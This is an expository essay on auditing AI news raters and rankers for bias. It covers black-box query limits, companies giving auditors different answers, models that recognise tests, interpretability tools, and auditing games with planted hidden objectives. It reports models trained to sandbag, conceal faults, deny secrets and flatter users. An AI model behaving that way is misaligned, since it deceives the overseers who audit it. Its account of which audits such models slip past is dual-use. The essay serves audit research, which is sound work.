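Rare faults are much easier to find if they occur together and the auditor knows where to look. Suppose all the misjudged articles are about local elections, a subject that accounts for 1 article in 1,000. The rater then misjudges a tenth of those articles, and 50 queries about local elections would reveal the fault 99.5 per cent of the time. An auditor who didn't think of local elections would still need the 30,000 queries. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to secretly favour a particular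 beneficiary. Auditors who did not know the beneficiary found nothing with fixed black-box tests, but screening the training data revealed the planted examples.

### Guarantees when the company can change its answers

Yan and Zhang (2022) ask in *Active Fairness Auditing* what an audit can guarantee if the company may replace its model afterwards. They study demographic parity, a kind of skew measured as the difference between two groups' pass rates. The company must keep every answer it gave the auditor, since the auditor could repeat those queries, but it can change all its other answers. An audit is "manipulation-proof" to within ε if every model the company could switch to under this rule has a parity gap within ε of the auditor's estimate.

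A random sample can give an accurate estimate without meeting this standard. Suppose there are 200 right-leaning articles and the rater passes 60 per cent of those the auditor checks.

| Articles checked | Articles passed | Lowest pass rate possible after a switch | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 15% | 90% |
| 100 | 60 | 30% | 80% |
| 190 | 114 | 57% | 62% |

With 100 articles checked, the company could reject all the others, leaving 60 passes out of 200, or accept them all, making 160.

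An auditor who knows what kind of model the company uses can get by with fewer queries. For example, if the rater passes every article whose accuracy is above some cut-off, one article that barely passes and one that barely fails determine nearly all the remaining answers. Yan and Zhang's best method chooses each query to minimise the number still needed in the worst case. Working out that choice exactly takes too much computation, so they also give a faster method that needs only somewhat more queries.

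The advantage of carefully chosen queries disappears for very flexible models. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that if a company's models can fit any pattern of answers, no way of choosing queries beats random sampling, because the auditor learns nothing about other articles from an answer about one. A similar limit applies to models that fit almost any pattern with a few errors. In experiments on common models for tabular data, the more flexible models left more room for manipulation. Large language models are very flexible, so an auditor should not expect carefully chosen queries to provide a guarantee. Godinot and colleagues hope their results will persuade regulators to demand more than black-box access.

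These worst-case results apply to a single audit, and an auditor who can return has a better chance of detecting a change. In the example with 100 articles checked, repeating the original queries would reveal nothing, because the company has left those answers unchanged. But if the company had rejected all the unchecked articles, only about 30 in a fresh random sample of 100 would pass, instead of 60.

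Garcia Bourrée and colleagues consider a company that gives an auditor different answers from those it gives the public. The auditor has a private set of examples with known correct answers, such as articles that fact-checkers have already assessed, and checks whether the company's answers are equal across groups and accurate enough to be believable. Suppose fact-checkers find 400 of 500 left-leaning articles reliable and 300 of 500 right-leaning ones, and the rater agrees with them exactly. To report equal pass rates, the company would have to give at least 100 wrong answers out of 1,000. The auditor would notice if they tolerated 5 per cent errors, but not if they tolerated 15 per cent.

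The examples must stay private, because Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company can always find answers that pass both checks if it knows what the auditor considers believable. A public benchmark therefore offers no protection against a dishonest company.

Even private examples help only if equal pass rates would conflict with the facts. Under the assumptions in Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' formula, the chance of detection falls to zero when the fact-checkers' assessments show no gap between the groups, since equal answers can then be accurate too. The check could therefore miss a news rater that treats equally reliable left- and right-leaning outlets alike during the audit but marks the right-leaning ones down in public use. To catch this, the auditor would have to look at the ratings the public gets.

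All three papers also concentrate on parity, so their guarantees concern skew and not the rater's objective.

### Models that suspect a test

A language model may also behave differently in a test because it recognises that it is being tested, even if nobody at the company intended this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems easier to oversee are weakening. In 96 per cent of cases in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure.

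Because a model may suspect that it is being tested, an auditor can't assume it took the test for ordinary work. Good behaviour in the test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. How much weaker depends on whether the suspicion is more common in tests than in use, and whether it changes what the model does. AISI says it cannot rule out such an effect in its own tests for sabotage of safety research.

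Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of whether coding agents respect warnings and in similar situations from real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models' written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57 to 84 per cent of test cases and 5 to 24 per cent of real ones. But all six models did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. If they had been trying to look good, one would expect them to do better in the test.

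This seems to be because the models often misunderstood what the test was for. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent when it thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions planted in its material. Hsu and Arnesen then ran an experiment in which telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

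The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and six models from one company are a small sample. Still, the study suggests that tests can overstate faults as well as hide them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* also reports that models which did better in the test tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing them.

Anthropic has looked for the effect inside its models. In 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, it found internal evidence linking the model's awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that Anthropic does little to estimate how large the effect on behaviour was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

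These studies concern agents and assistants, and raters may differ. But a language model asked to rate the *Courier* could guess that the auditor is checking for political bias, which would probably shrink the masthead's effect, or testing its knowledge of the outlet's record, which would probably enlarge it. An auditor could adapt Hsu and Arnesen's experiment by repeating the masthead test with several stated purposes. If the effect stays the same, the model's guesses about the purpose are less likely to explain it. If the effect changes, the auditor should rely more on evidence from ordinary use.

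### Testing what the public gets

Unannounced tests make it harder for a company to prepare. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues say that current regulatory practice requires auditors to notify platforms in advance. Their analysis also assumes the worst case, in which the company receives all the queries at once and can identify every one. An auditor who sends queries over several months, through ordinary accounts, gives the company much less information for identifying them. A model might still recognise an artificial article, so auditors should use real ones where possible.

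Another remedy is to sample live traffic at random. The company would record every rating, and the auditor would choose which records to examine after they were stored. It matters who chooses, because *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that a sample can look representative and satisfy a fairness measure even when the full data do not. The paper recommends that auditors choose the sample themselves, keep access to the full data or the right to request more, and use large samples, which it describes as the most effective protection in practice.

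Live records show what the public received, but they don't include the same article under a different masthead. An auditor could take a random sample of the recorded articles, change only the masthead, and submit both versions of each. Checking whether the unedited versions get their recorded scores would also show whether the auditor was testing the system the public used.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used recorded traffic to predict a new model's behaviour. They took random conversations from users of an earlier OpenAI model, had the new model write the next reply, and used another model to count 20 kinds of fault. In the 13 cases that could be compared and where the fault rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method correctly predicted the direction of change 12 times. Tests built from prompts that had caused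 trouble before did so 7 times. The new model suspected it was being tested about as rarely in the replayed conversations as in real use.

The predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, the method predicted one fault at a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Overall, the method did not significantly beat a forecast that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. Most of the largest errors arose because the simulated environment differed from the live one. With a perfect copy of the live environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

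Replaying traffic should be simpler for a rater that scores one article at a time, because there is no conversation or software environment to reproduce. Outsiders can try a weaker version without the company's records. Williams and colleagues found that WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, still gave informative predictions. But a random sample of traffic will contain few examples of rare faults. OpenAI therefore also uses AI agents that search for failures by repeatedly changing the task. This search can find a fault but cannot measure how often users encounter it.

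If a company gives auditors a special interface, the auditors should compare it with the public one. If the two interfaces rate 1 per cent of articles differently, submitting 300 random articles to both gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one difference. Language models sometimes rate the same article differently each time, so the auditors should also submit each article twice to each interface and check whether ratings differ more between the interfaces than within each one. The comparison is harder for personalised feeds, where two ordinary users may legitimately see different results.

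Even if the audited rater is identical to the one in use, the next update can make them differ. A company could commit to using a recorded version of its rater and agree to notify the auditor before changing it. The commitment should cover the instructions, settings and filters as well as the model's weights, because a change to any of them can alter the ratings. A regulator could make the approval lapse when the version changes, though this would need cryptographic proof or some other way to check which model ran.

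Requiring a full audit after every small update would discourage companies from fixing faults. Auditors could instead repeat a short test at each update and do a full audit only if the ratings moved by more than an agreed amount. The short test should include some articles from the last audit, to show which ratings changed, and some that the company has not seen the auditor use.

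## Do auditors find more when they can see scores and internal activity?

A scoring rule is hard to recover largely because the auditor sees only the order of the items. For the ranker that scores outlets as w × reliability + (1 − w) × demand, the order A, B, C fitted any w from 0.571 to 1. But outlet A's score is 0.2 + 0.7w, so if the company discloses that A scored 0.69, the auditor can calculate that w is 0.7.

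An auditor can use a second score to test whether the rule has the assumed form. B has 0.6 on both attributes, so it should score 0.6 whatever w is. If it scores 0.66, the ranker is using another attribute or combining these two differently. An auditor who saw only the order couldn't detect this, because B would still fall between A (0.69) and C (0.48).

Raw scores can let an auditor separate the effects of two attributes even when they are perfectly correlated. In the pool where political lean L equals 1 − reliability R, the score aR − bL becomes (a + b)R − b. Plotting scores against reliability gives a line with slope a + b and intercept −b, from which the auditor can work out both weights. This fails if the ranker adds an unknown constant to every score, or if the company shifts the scores before releasing them, because the intercept then no longer equals −b.

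A language model's equivalent of a score is the probability it assigns to each verdict. Suppose a model calls the *Courier* unreliable with probability 0.62 under its own masthead and 0.58 under a left-leaning one. If the model always gives its more probable verdict, an auditor who sees only verdicts will get "unreliable" both times. If it picks verdicts at random according to their probabilities, the auditor must submit each version about 2,350 times for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. An auditor who can see the probabilities needs one query per version.

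A score combines a rater's beliefs with its values, so an auditor who sees that raters P and Q both give the *Courier* exactly 0.60 can't tell which of them penalises its politics. The auditor needs to see the separate components of each score.

### Separating predictions from weights

Some rankers calculate their scores in parts. Social media feeds commonly predict how likely a user is to take each of several actions, such as liking or replying to a post, then multiply each probability by a weight and add the results. Suppose a feed weights likes at 1 and replies at 10.

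| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Right-leaning | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

An auditor who saw only the total scores would know that the feed preferred the right-leaning post. Seeing the probabilities and weights behind those totals helps explain why. The probabilities are estimates of what users will do, while the platform chose the weights. With these probabilities, the right-leaning post comes first only if a reply counts for more than 2.5 likes. The platform can't attribute the result to user demand alone, because it also depends on how the platform chose to weight replies relative to likes.

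The auditor can then check each part. If only 1 per cent of viewers reply to posts with a predicted reply rate of 3 per cent, the predictions are wrong, and the auditor can check whether they are wrong more often for one side. If a post scores 0.40 when its predictions and weights add up to 0.35, something else is raising its score. Such data could help settle the dispute over TikTok, where Ibrahim and colleagues could not rule out a measure of demand hidden from outsiders as an explanation.

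A feed's predictions aren't fully separate from its weights. It learns to predict replies from users' reactions to posts it has already shown them, and earlier weights helped determine which posts those were. A heavy weight on replies may also favour one side without anyone at the company intending it.

### The case for looking inside

A language model that rates news outlets doesn't use a short formula that could be disclosed. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors should be able to examine such a model's internal workings. They report that Google, when lobbying the EU over its AI Act, claimed there would always be better ways than reading source code to verify a system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs. They call this claim unsubstantiated.

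They give several reasons why auditors shouldn't rely on queries. There are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and can miss unusual failures. The results depend on those guesses, and a system can pass a statistical test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased. Outsiders can't test a system's components separately, such as a filter that removes articles before the model rates them. A language model's explanations of its decisions often don't match its actual reasoning. And when queries do reveal a fault, they provide little information about how to fix it.

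Casper and colleagues say white-box access helps in three ways. Gradients let auditors search efficiently for inputs that make a model fail, instead of searching largely by trial and error. Interpretability tools, meant to explain a model's internal activity, can show what the model knows and how it reaches decisions. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities the model doesn't normally display.

They give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. Queries can only provide examples of it pandering or not pandering. But if a classifier trained on the model's activations cannot predict whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot won't pander in this way.

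The argument is less useful for a news rater. A competent language model that reads the *Courier*'s homepage will almost certainly detect that the outlet is conservative, as a human editor would. A classifier will therefore probably find that leaning in the model's activations whether or not it affects the rating. Swapping the masthead tests more directly whether the leaning affects the rating.

### Finding the attributes that matter

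In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested interpretability tools on models that resemble raters. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named attributes. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of them. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

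When the models had no training in explaining themselves, the auditor predicted 75.0 per cent of decisions correctly without a tool. The best tool, which uses gradients to estimate how much each attribute contributed to a decision, raised this to 79.7 per cent. It helped more with identifying the attributes in the rule, raising the auditor's F1 score from 0.62 to 0.78. Tools that did not use gradients in this way did not reliably improve the auditor's results. Most of them detected which attributes were present and what values they had, rather than whether the model's rule used them. Similarly, a news auditor who finds political leaning in a rater's activations still does not know whether the rater uses it to judge quality.

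Zhong and colleagues also trained some models to explain their rules truthfully and others to give a convincing false explanation. Asking the truthful models for their rules worked at least as well as any tool, with 81.8 per cent of predictions correct. When the models gave false explanations, asking led to 73.1 per cent accuracy, slightly worse than having only the ten decisions, while the gradient tool still reached 78.7 per cent. This supports Casper and colleagues' warning about models' explanations and their case for access to gradients.

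The gradient tool improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points when the auditor had only three decisions to study, and this advantage shrank as the number of decisions grew. The auditor also had to work with randomly chosen decisions. Someone who can query a news rater thousands of times and vary one attribute at a time would probably gain less from gradients.

### Fine-tuning as a test

Fine-tuning could help distinguish incompetence from a misaligned objective, because Shah and colleagues' definition depends on whether a little fine-tuning brings out the missing ability.

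Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tried something similar on models that other researchers had trained to hide their abilities in tests. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every underperforming model. But it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. Likewise, if a rater judges the *Courier* more accurately after fine-tuning, the auditor would need to check whether the rater already had that ability or learned it from the fine-tuning.

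*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026) presents a proof of concept for using the way a model learns as evidence of what is already in it. To use the method, an auditor needs examples of the behaviour they suspect, and nobody yet knows how often it misses a hidden behaviour or reports one that isn't there.

### Auditing games

Researchers can measure how much access helps auditors with an auditing game, in which one group gives a model a hidden fault and others try to find it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known biases in reward models, and then trained it not to reveal this. The model's hidden objective was, in effect, to do whatever a flawed rater would score highly.

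Three of the four teams that investigated the model succeeded. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), they used behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of training data, but relied heavily on samples of that data. The fourth team, which had no access to the data, failed. The game is therefore better evidence that training records help auditors than that activations do.

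AI agents later played the same game, so it could be attempted many more times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, and the success rate rose to 42 per cent when many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to winning. One agent used an interpretability tool to hypothesise that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this with further tests.

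Agents with a newer tool outperformed the alternatives in the Marks game and could win without seeing the training data. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build the tool by training one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. A closer reconstruction means the description carried more information. The descriptions sometimes contain false claims about the text the model is reading, so the researchers look for recurring themes instead of trusting details.

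### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares auditing tools on 56 models, because a single model is a weak basis for comparison. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in copies of a Llama model, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests and scepticism about AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an examination counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right.

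| Tool added to ordinary chat | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Choosing how the model's reply begins, with help | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with help | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with help | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

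"With help" means another language model wrote many varied prompts for the investigator. Without it, the same three techniques left the success rate at about 35 per cent, partly because the investigator seldom used them or used them badly.

No white-box tool matched the best black-box ones, though some helped with particular models. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. One of them identified regulation-related topics in the activations of a model sceptical of AI regulation. This led the investigator to the right answer in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone and 15 of 16 using each of two of the assisted black-box techniques.

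The models that were hardest to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training not to confess. The auditors' average success rate on these models was 22.2 per cent across all the tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Steering adds a chosen pattern to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction. In AuditBench, steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have, which led the investigator to pursue false leads. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that an improved version raised the success rate on the models trained on documents from 35–39 per cent with the original steering tool to 83–91 per cent. The best black-box technique did about as well on the same models, at 83–87 per cent. White-box tools may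 therefore have done poorly in AuditBench partly because of their design, at least on the easier models.

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't show how often an investigator would accuse a sound model. Taylor and colleagues included three honest models with odd but harmless habits, and the auditors wrongly accused all of them in the first round. By contrast, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an AI auditor identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared two harmless ones. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing. A commercial news rater probably hasn't had such training either, but a slight political penalty is harder to notice than sabotage.

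### How black is the box?

The three best tools in AuditBench count as black-box because they use only text, but they require more control than a chat window gives. Choosing how a reply begins requires inserting words into the model's side of the conversation. Having the model write the user's next message requires inserting the marker that opens a user's turn. Having the model continue raw text requires an interface with no conversation format.

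Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can do all three. An auditor of a commercial model can do only what the company's interface supports. For someone limited to ordinary chat, the relevant success rate in AuditBench is therefore about 35 per cent, not 58.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret but deny knowing it. One kind, for example, gave advice suited to a woman while claiming not to know the user's gender. Writing the start of the model's reply, or having the model write the user's message, exposed the secret more than 90 per cent of the time for two of the three kinds of model. White-box tools also helped, but less. One reason is that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so the secret may not appear in its activations.

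Many raters don't converse. A reward model, for example, returns only a number, so an auditor can't ask it for its reasons or get it to finish a sentence. But the auditor can have it score any text, and white-box access would add gradients that estimate which words raised or lowered the score. Some internal evidence can be simpler than gradients, such as the word probabilities to which Christian and colleagues traced their "Love" and "Freedom" results.

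### When the reasoning gives the bias away

Of these experiments, the one most like an audit for unfair judgement comes from medicine. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) gave each language model a bias towards diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or giving Asian patients low doses. They had an AI auditor investigate 163 of these models. For each one, the auditor started with ten answers that showed the bias, could question the model further, and received a score from 1 to 5 for how well it described the bias.

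Wang and colleagues trained the models only on which answer to choose, so any reasoning they gave when asked to think step by step came from the original model. Some models often mentioned the patient's race, sex or age as a reason for a biased answer, while others rarely did. When the auditor had no white-box tools, it did better on models that mentioned these traits more often, with a correlation of 0.79. Some of that correlation may reflect differences between the three biases, since the auditor found the racial bias easiest to identify and the age bias hardest.

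All three white-box tools that Wang and colleagues tried helped with the racial bias, but steering made the auditor worse at identifying the age bias. The result suggests that auditors of a news rater should ask to see any written reasoning behind a rating. They have a strong lead if the reasoning includes a claim that a conservative outlet deserves a lower score. If the reasoning contains nothing about politics, they still have to test whether the masthead affects the rating, because a model can use an attribute that doesn't appear in its written reasoning.

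### Why planted faults may mislead

Almost all of this evidence comes from faults that researchers planted, because they need to know the right answer to judge an audit. But training a model on a narrow set of examples can leave traces that a natural fault would not. Cywiński and colleagues found that an early version of their experiment made white-box tools look unrealistically effective. They reduced the problem by mixing ten times as much unrelated conversation into the training data for the affected models.

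Planting a fault in a model can also make some tools look worse than they are. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of Zhong and colleagues' models with a method that did less damage to their general abilities. One interpretability tool, which translates a model's intermediate activations into likely next words, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. The original training may therefore partly explain the tool's poor results in Zhong and colleagues' study.

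In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied faults that nobody had planted. They ran language models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had an AI investigator look for unexpected behaviour and edit the prompts to find its cause. In one case, Google's Gemma model explained a function that returned whole numbers from 2 to 11 but gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had been causing most of the errors.

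Karvonen and colleagues then asked other language models to predict whether an edit would change a behaviour. Some could use tools that read the original model's activations, including Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method. None of the three tools improved predictions about either model studied, whichever of three companies' models made the predictions. The tools' descriptions usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method produced an explicit causal statement for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that did change behaviour.

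Activation tools may do better on planted faults because a planted fault often shows up as a concept unrelated to the text the model is reading. If someone had trained a news rater to favour a party, the party's name might appear in its activations while it read a football report. If a rater had instead picked up a habit of marking down conservative prose, its activations might show only that the prose was conservative, and a fair rater's activations would show that too.

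For such a habit, editing the input is more direct, and it is cheap. Each full investigation by Karvonen and colleagues cost about $1 to $2. They acknowledge that their test leaves out methods that alter a model's activations, and that analysing the model's weights or the connections between its components might reveal causes that activations alone do not.

Interpretability tools might still help auditors choose what to test. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. This led them to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies. But Karvonen and colleagues examined four such published cases, including this one, and found that a language model could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour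 alone.

Auditors most need the tools for questions they can't answer by making edits, such as whether a rater's unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a rating. For those questions, they also have no independent way to check the tools' results.

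## What do guidelines, reward specifications and training records add?

Queries and interpretability tools both start from a finished rater. A process audit starts with the decisions people made while building it, and follows them from the written definition of quality to the version now in use. For a language model that rates news outlets, the auditor could work through seven links:

| Link | What to request | Check to run | Fault it can reveal |
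|---|---|---|---|
| Written standard | Every version of the quality guidelines | Mark each criterion that could stand in for popularity or politics | The developer defined quality badly |
| Instructions to human raters | Training material and worked examples | Count how many of the "bad" examples lean each way | Raters learned a different rule from the written one |
| Labels | Individual ratings, with an anonymous code for each rater | Have new raters relabel a blind random sample | Raters departed from their instructions |
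| Reward specification | Every reward signal and its weight | Recalculate scores under other weights | User approval outweighs accuracy |
| Trained model | The stored model, its training data and settings | Compare its ratings with labels it never saw in training | The model learned something other than the standard |
| Deployed prompt | The full instructions and filters around the model | Rate the same outlets with and without each instruction | Someone added a preference after training |
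| Later changes | A dated log, with the name of whoever approved each change | Run one fixed test set before and after each change | An untested change altered the ratings |

An auditor who has the training labels can check them by having some of the articles rated again. Suppose the original human raters called 40 per cent of right-leaning articles low quality, but only 20 per cent of left-leaning ones. The auditor draws 200 of each and gives them to new raters, who follow the same guidelines but can't see the mastheads or the original labels. If the new raters call 25 per cent of the right-leaning articles and 20 per cent of the left-leaning ones low quality, the articles themselves explain only 5 points of the original 20-point gap.

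The other 15 points come from the mastheads or the original raters, so the auditor asks a second new group to label the same articles with the mastheads showing. If this group calls 40 per cent of the right-leaning articles low quality, the auditor should check what the guidelines tell raters to infer from an outlet's name. If it calls only 25 per cent low quality, the original raters probably departed from the guidelines. Relabelling can't reveal a fault in the guidelines, because the new raters follow them too.

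### How do Google's guidelines affect its ranking?

Google publishes the guidelines that its third-party raters use to judge search results. Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* (2025) lists five updates between December 2022 and September 2025. Google said the last was minor and did not change its guidance on rating. But according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions*, the update reworded the "YMYL Society" category, which had covered "issues of public interest" and "trust in public institutions". (YMYL stands for "Your Money or Your Life", Google's name for topics on which bad information could do serious harm.) Much of a regional newspaper's reporting could fall under YMYL Society, so an auditor studying ratings from 2024 would need the 2024 wording.

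Google says the ratings do not directly affect where a page appears. It uses them to test changes to the search engine. Typically, a rater compares the current results for a query with those from a proposed new version and judges whether the pages are a helpful match. Google says its hundreds of thousands of experiments a year, together with raters' feedback, lead to thousands of improvements. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: Search Quality Raters Guidelines Not A Guide For Search Rankings* (2026) quotes Google's John Mueller warning that the guidelines are not a guide to ranking, but adds that they do describe the pages Google wants to rank. The guidelines are therefore evidence of the specified objective, though not of the formula Google uses to pursue it.

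Raters' prejudices could still affect the ranking through these tests. Suppose a proposed version replaces a right-leaning outlet with a left-leaning one in 10 per cent of results, and the replacements are less accurate by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Average accuracy falls by 0.005. But if raters mark every right-leaning outlet down by 0.1, they score each replacement 0.05 higher than the outlet it replaced, and the average rating rises by 0.005. A company that relied on the ratings would adopt the worse version, even though no rating directly changed any site's position.

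Google also runs its own tests, which might catch such a mistake. To find out whether they do, an auditor would need the results of past experiments, including those on changes Google abandoned. The auditor could take pages that moved up or down in each experiment, have new raters judge them blind, and check whether Google had adopted changes that moved right-leaning outlets down without improving quality.

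### Rewarding what users like

Anyone who talked to GPT-4o in late April 2025 could discover that it flattered people, but couldn't tell from its answers whether OpenAI had wanted this. OpenAI's written standard, the Model Spec, explicitly discourages sycophancy, so the fault had arisen at a later stage. OpenAI traced part of it to the reward specification, where it had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

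A simple example shows why the weight on such a signal matters. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the total reward is

main reward + v × approval,

the flattering answer wins when 0.7 + 0.9v is greater than 0.8 + 0.5v, which means v > 0.25. An auditor who has the specification and some scored examples can find this tipping point before anyone trains the model.

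The GPT-4o update would have been harder to judge, because it combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new uses of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of its pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway because the users who tried it seemed to like it. An auditor reading those records beforehand would have found the missing test and the testers' unresolved doubts, which are good reasons to delay a release even if they don't prove that anything is wrong.

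OpenAI's explanation is more specific than anything an outsider could have established from the model's answers, but it isn't conclusive. The company called it an early assessment and didn't estimate how much each change had contributed. Measuring the effect of the thumbs signal would require retraining the model without it and comparing the two versions.

Outsiders could suspect that Facebook's News Feed favoured posts that made people angry. Facebook's internal documents confirmed a narrower point, that an emoji reaction counted for five times as much as a like. The documents also show that a member of staff warned this could produce a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*.

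Facebook gave "angry", "love" and the other reactions the same weight, five times that of a like, though headlines such as The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* can give the impression that it singled out anger. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out the equal weights in a commentary defending the company. It added that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", and argued that "love" therefore did far more to promote posts.

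That is a good reply to the charge that Facebook set out to reward anger, but a weaker defence of the feed's effects, because ranking depends on the reactions to each post. With these weights, a post with 100 angry reactions earns 500 points and ranks above one with 400 likes. If reactions and likes counted equally, it would rank below. Facebook later cut the weight of "angry" to zero. An auditor who knows the weights can work out that such reversals were possible, but would need records of real posts to find out how often they happened.

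### Instructions in the prompt

A company can change a rater without retraining it. OpenAI first responded to GPT-4o's flattery by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. OpenAI began fully withdrawing the update the next day. An auditor who had only the training records would have missed the prompt edit.

The clearest example of a preference in a prompt comes from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025 users found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change and said the company had reversed it as soon as people pointed it out.

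Without the prompt, an auditor could have asked Grok about misinformation many times and noticed that certain articles never appeared. The search tool might have failed to find them, or the model might have judged them unreliable. The instruction shows that neither is the whole explanation, because it excludes sources for their conclusions, regardless of their accuracy. This is direct evidence that the specified objective was misaligned, which an auditor can rarely get from outputs alone.

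The prompt's wording doesn't show who was responsible for the change. Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made it without asking for confirmation, and said Musk was not involved. An auditor could check that account against a log of changes and approvals. Babuschkin also presented the episode as proof that keeping prompts open works, but The Decoder's *X chatbot Grok 3 rebels against Musk and Trump* (2025) notes that the prompt included an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin said this was a precaution against the prompt appearing in answers by accident. An auditor should get the prompt from the company's records, since a model's recitation of its instructions may be incomplete or wrong.

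In July 2025 xAI changed the prompt again, telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*). The effect of this instruction is harder to judge by reading it, because it names no party and could either just make Grok more careful or make it distrust accurate reporting. An auditor would have to give Grok the same articles with and without the instruction and compare the results. Prompts can also have less effect than their wording suggests. When Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any source, it made little difference.

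### What X published and what it left out

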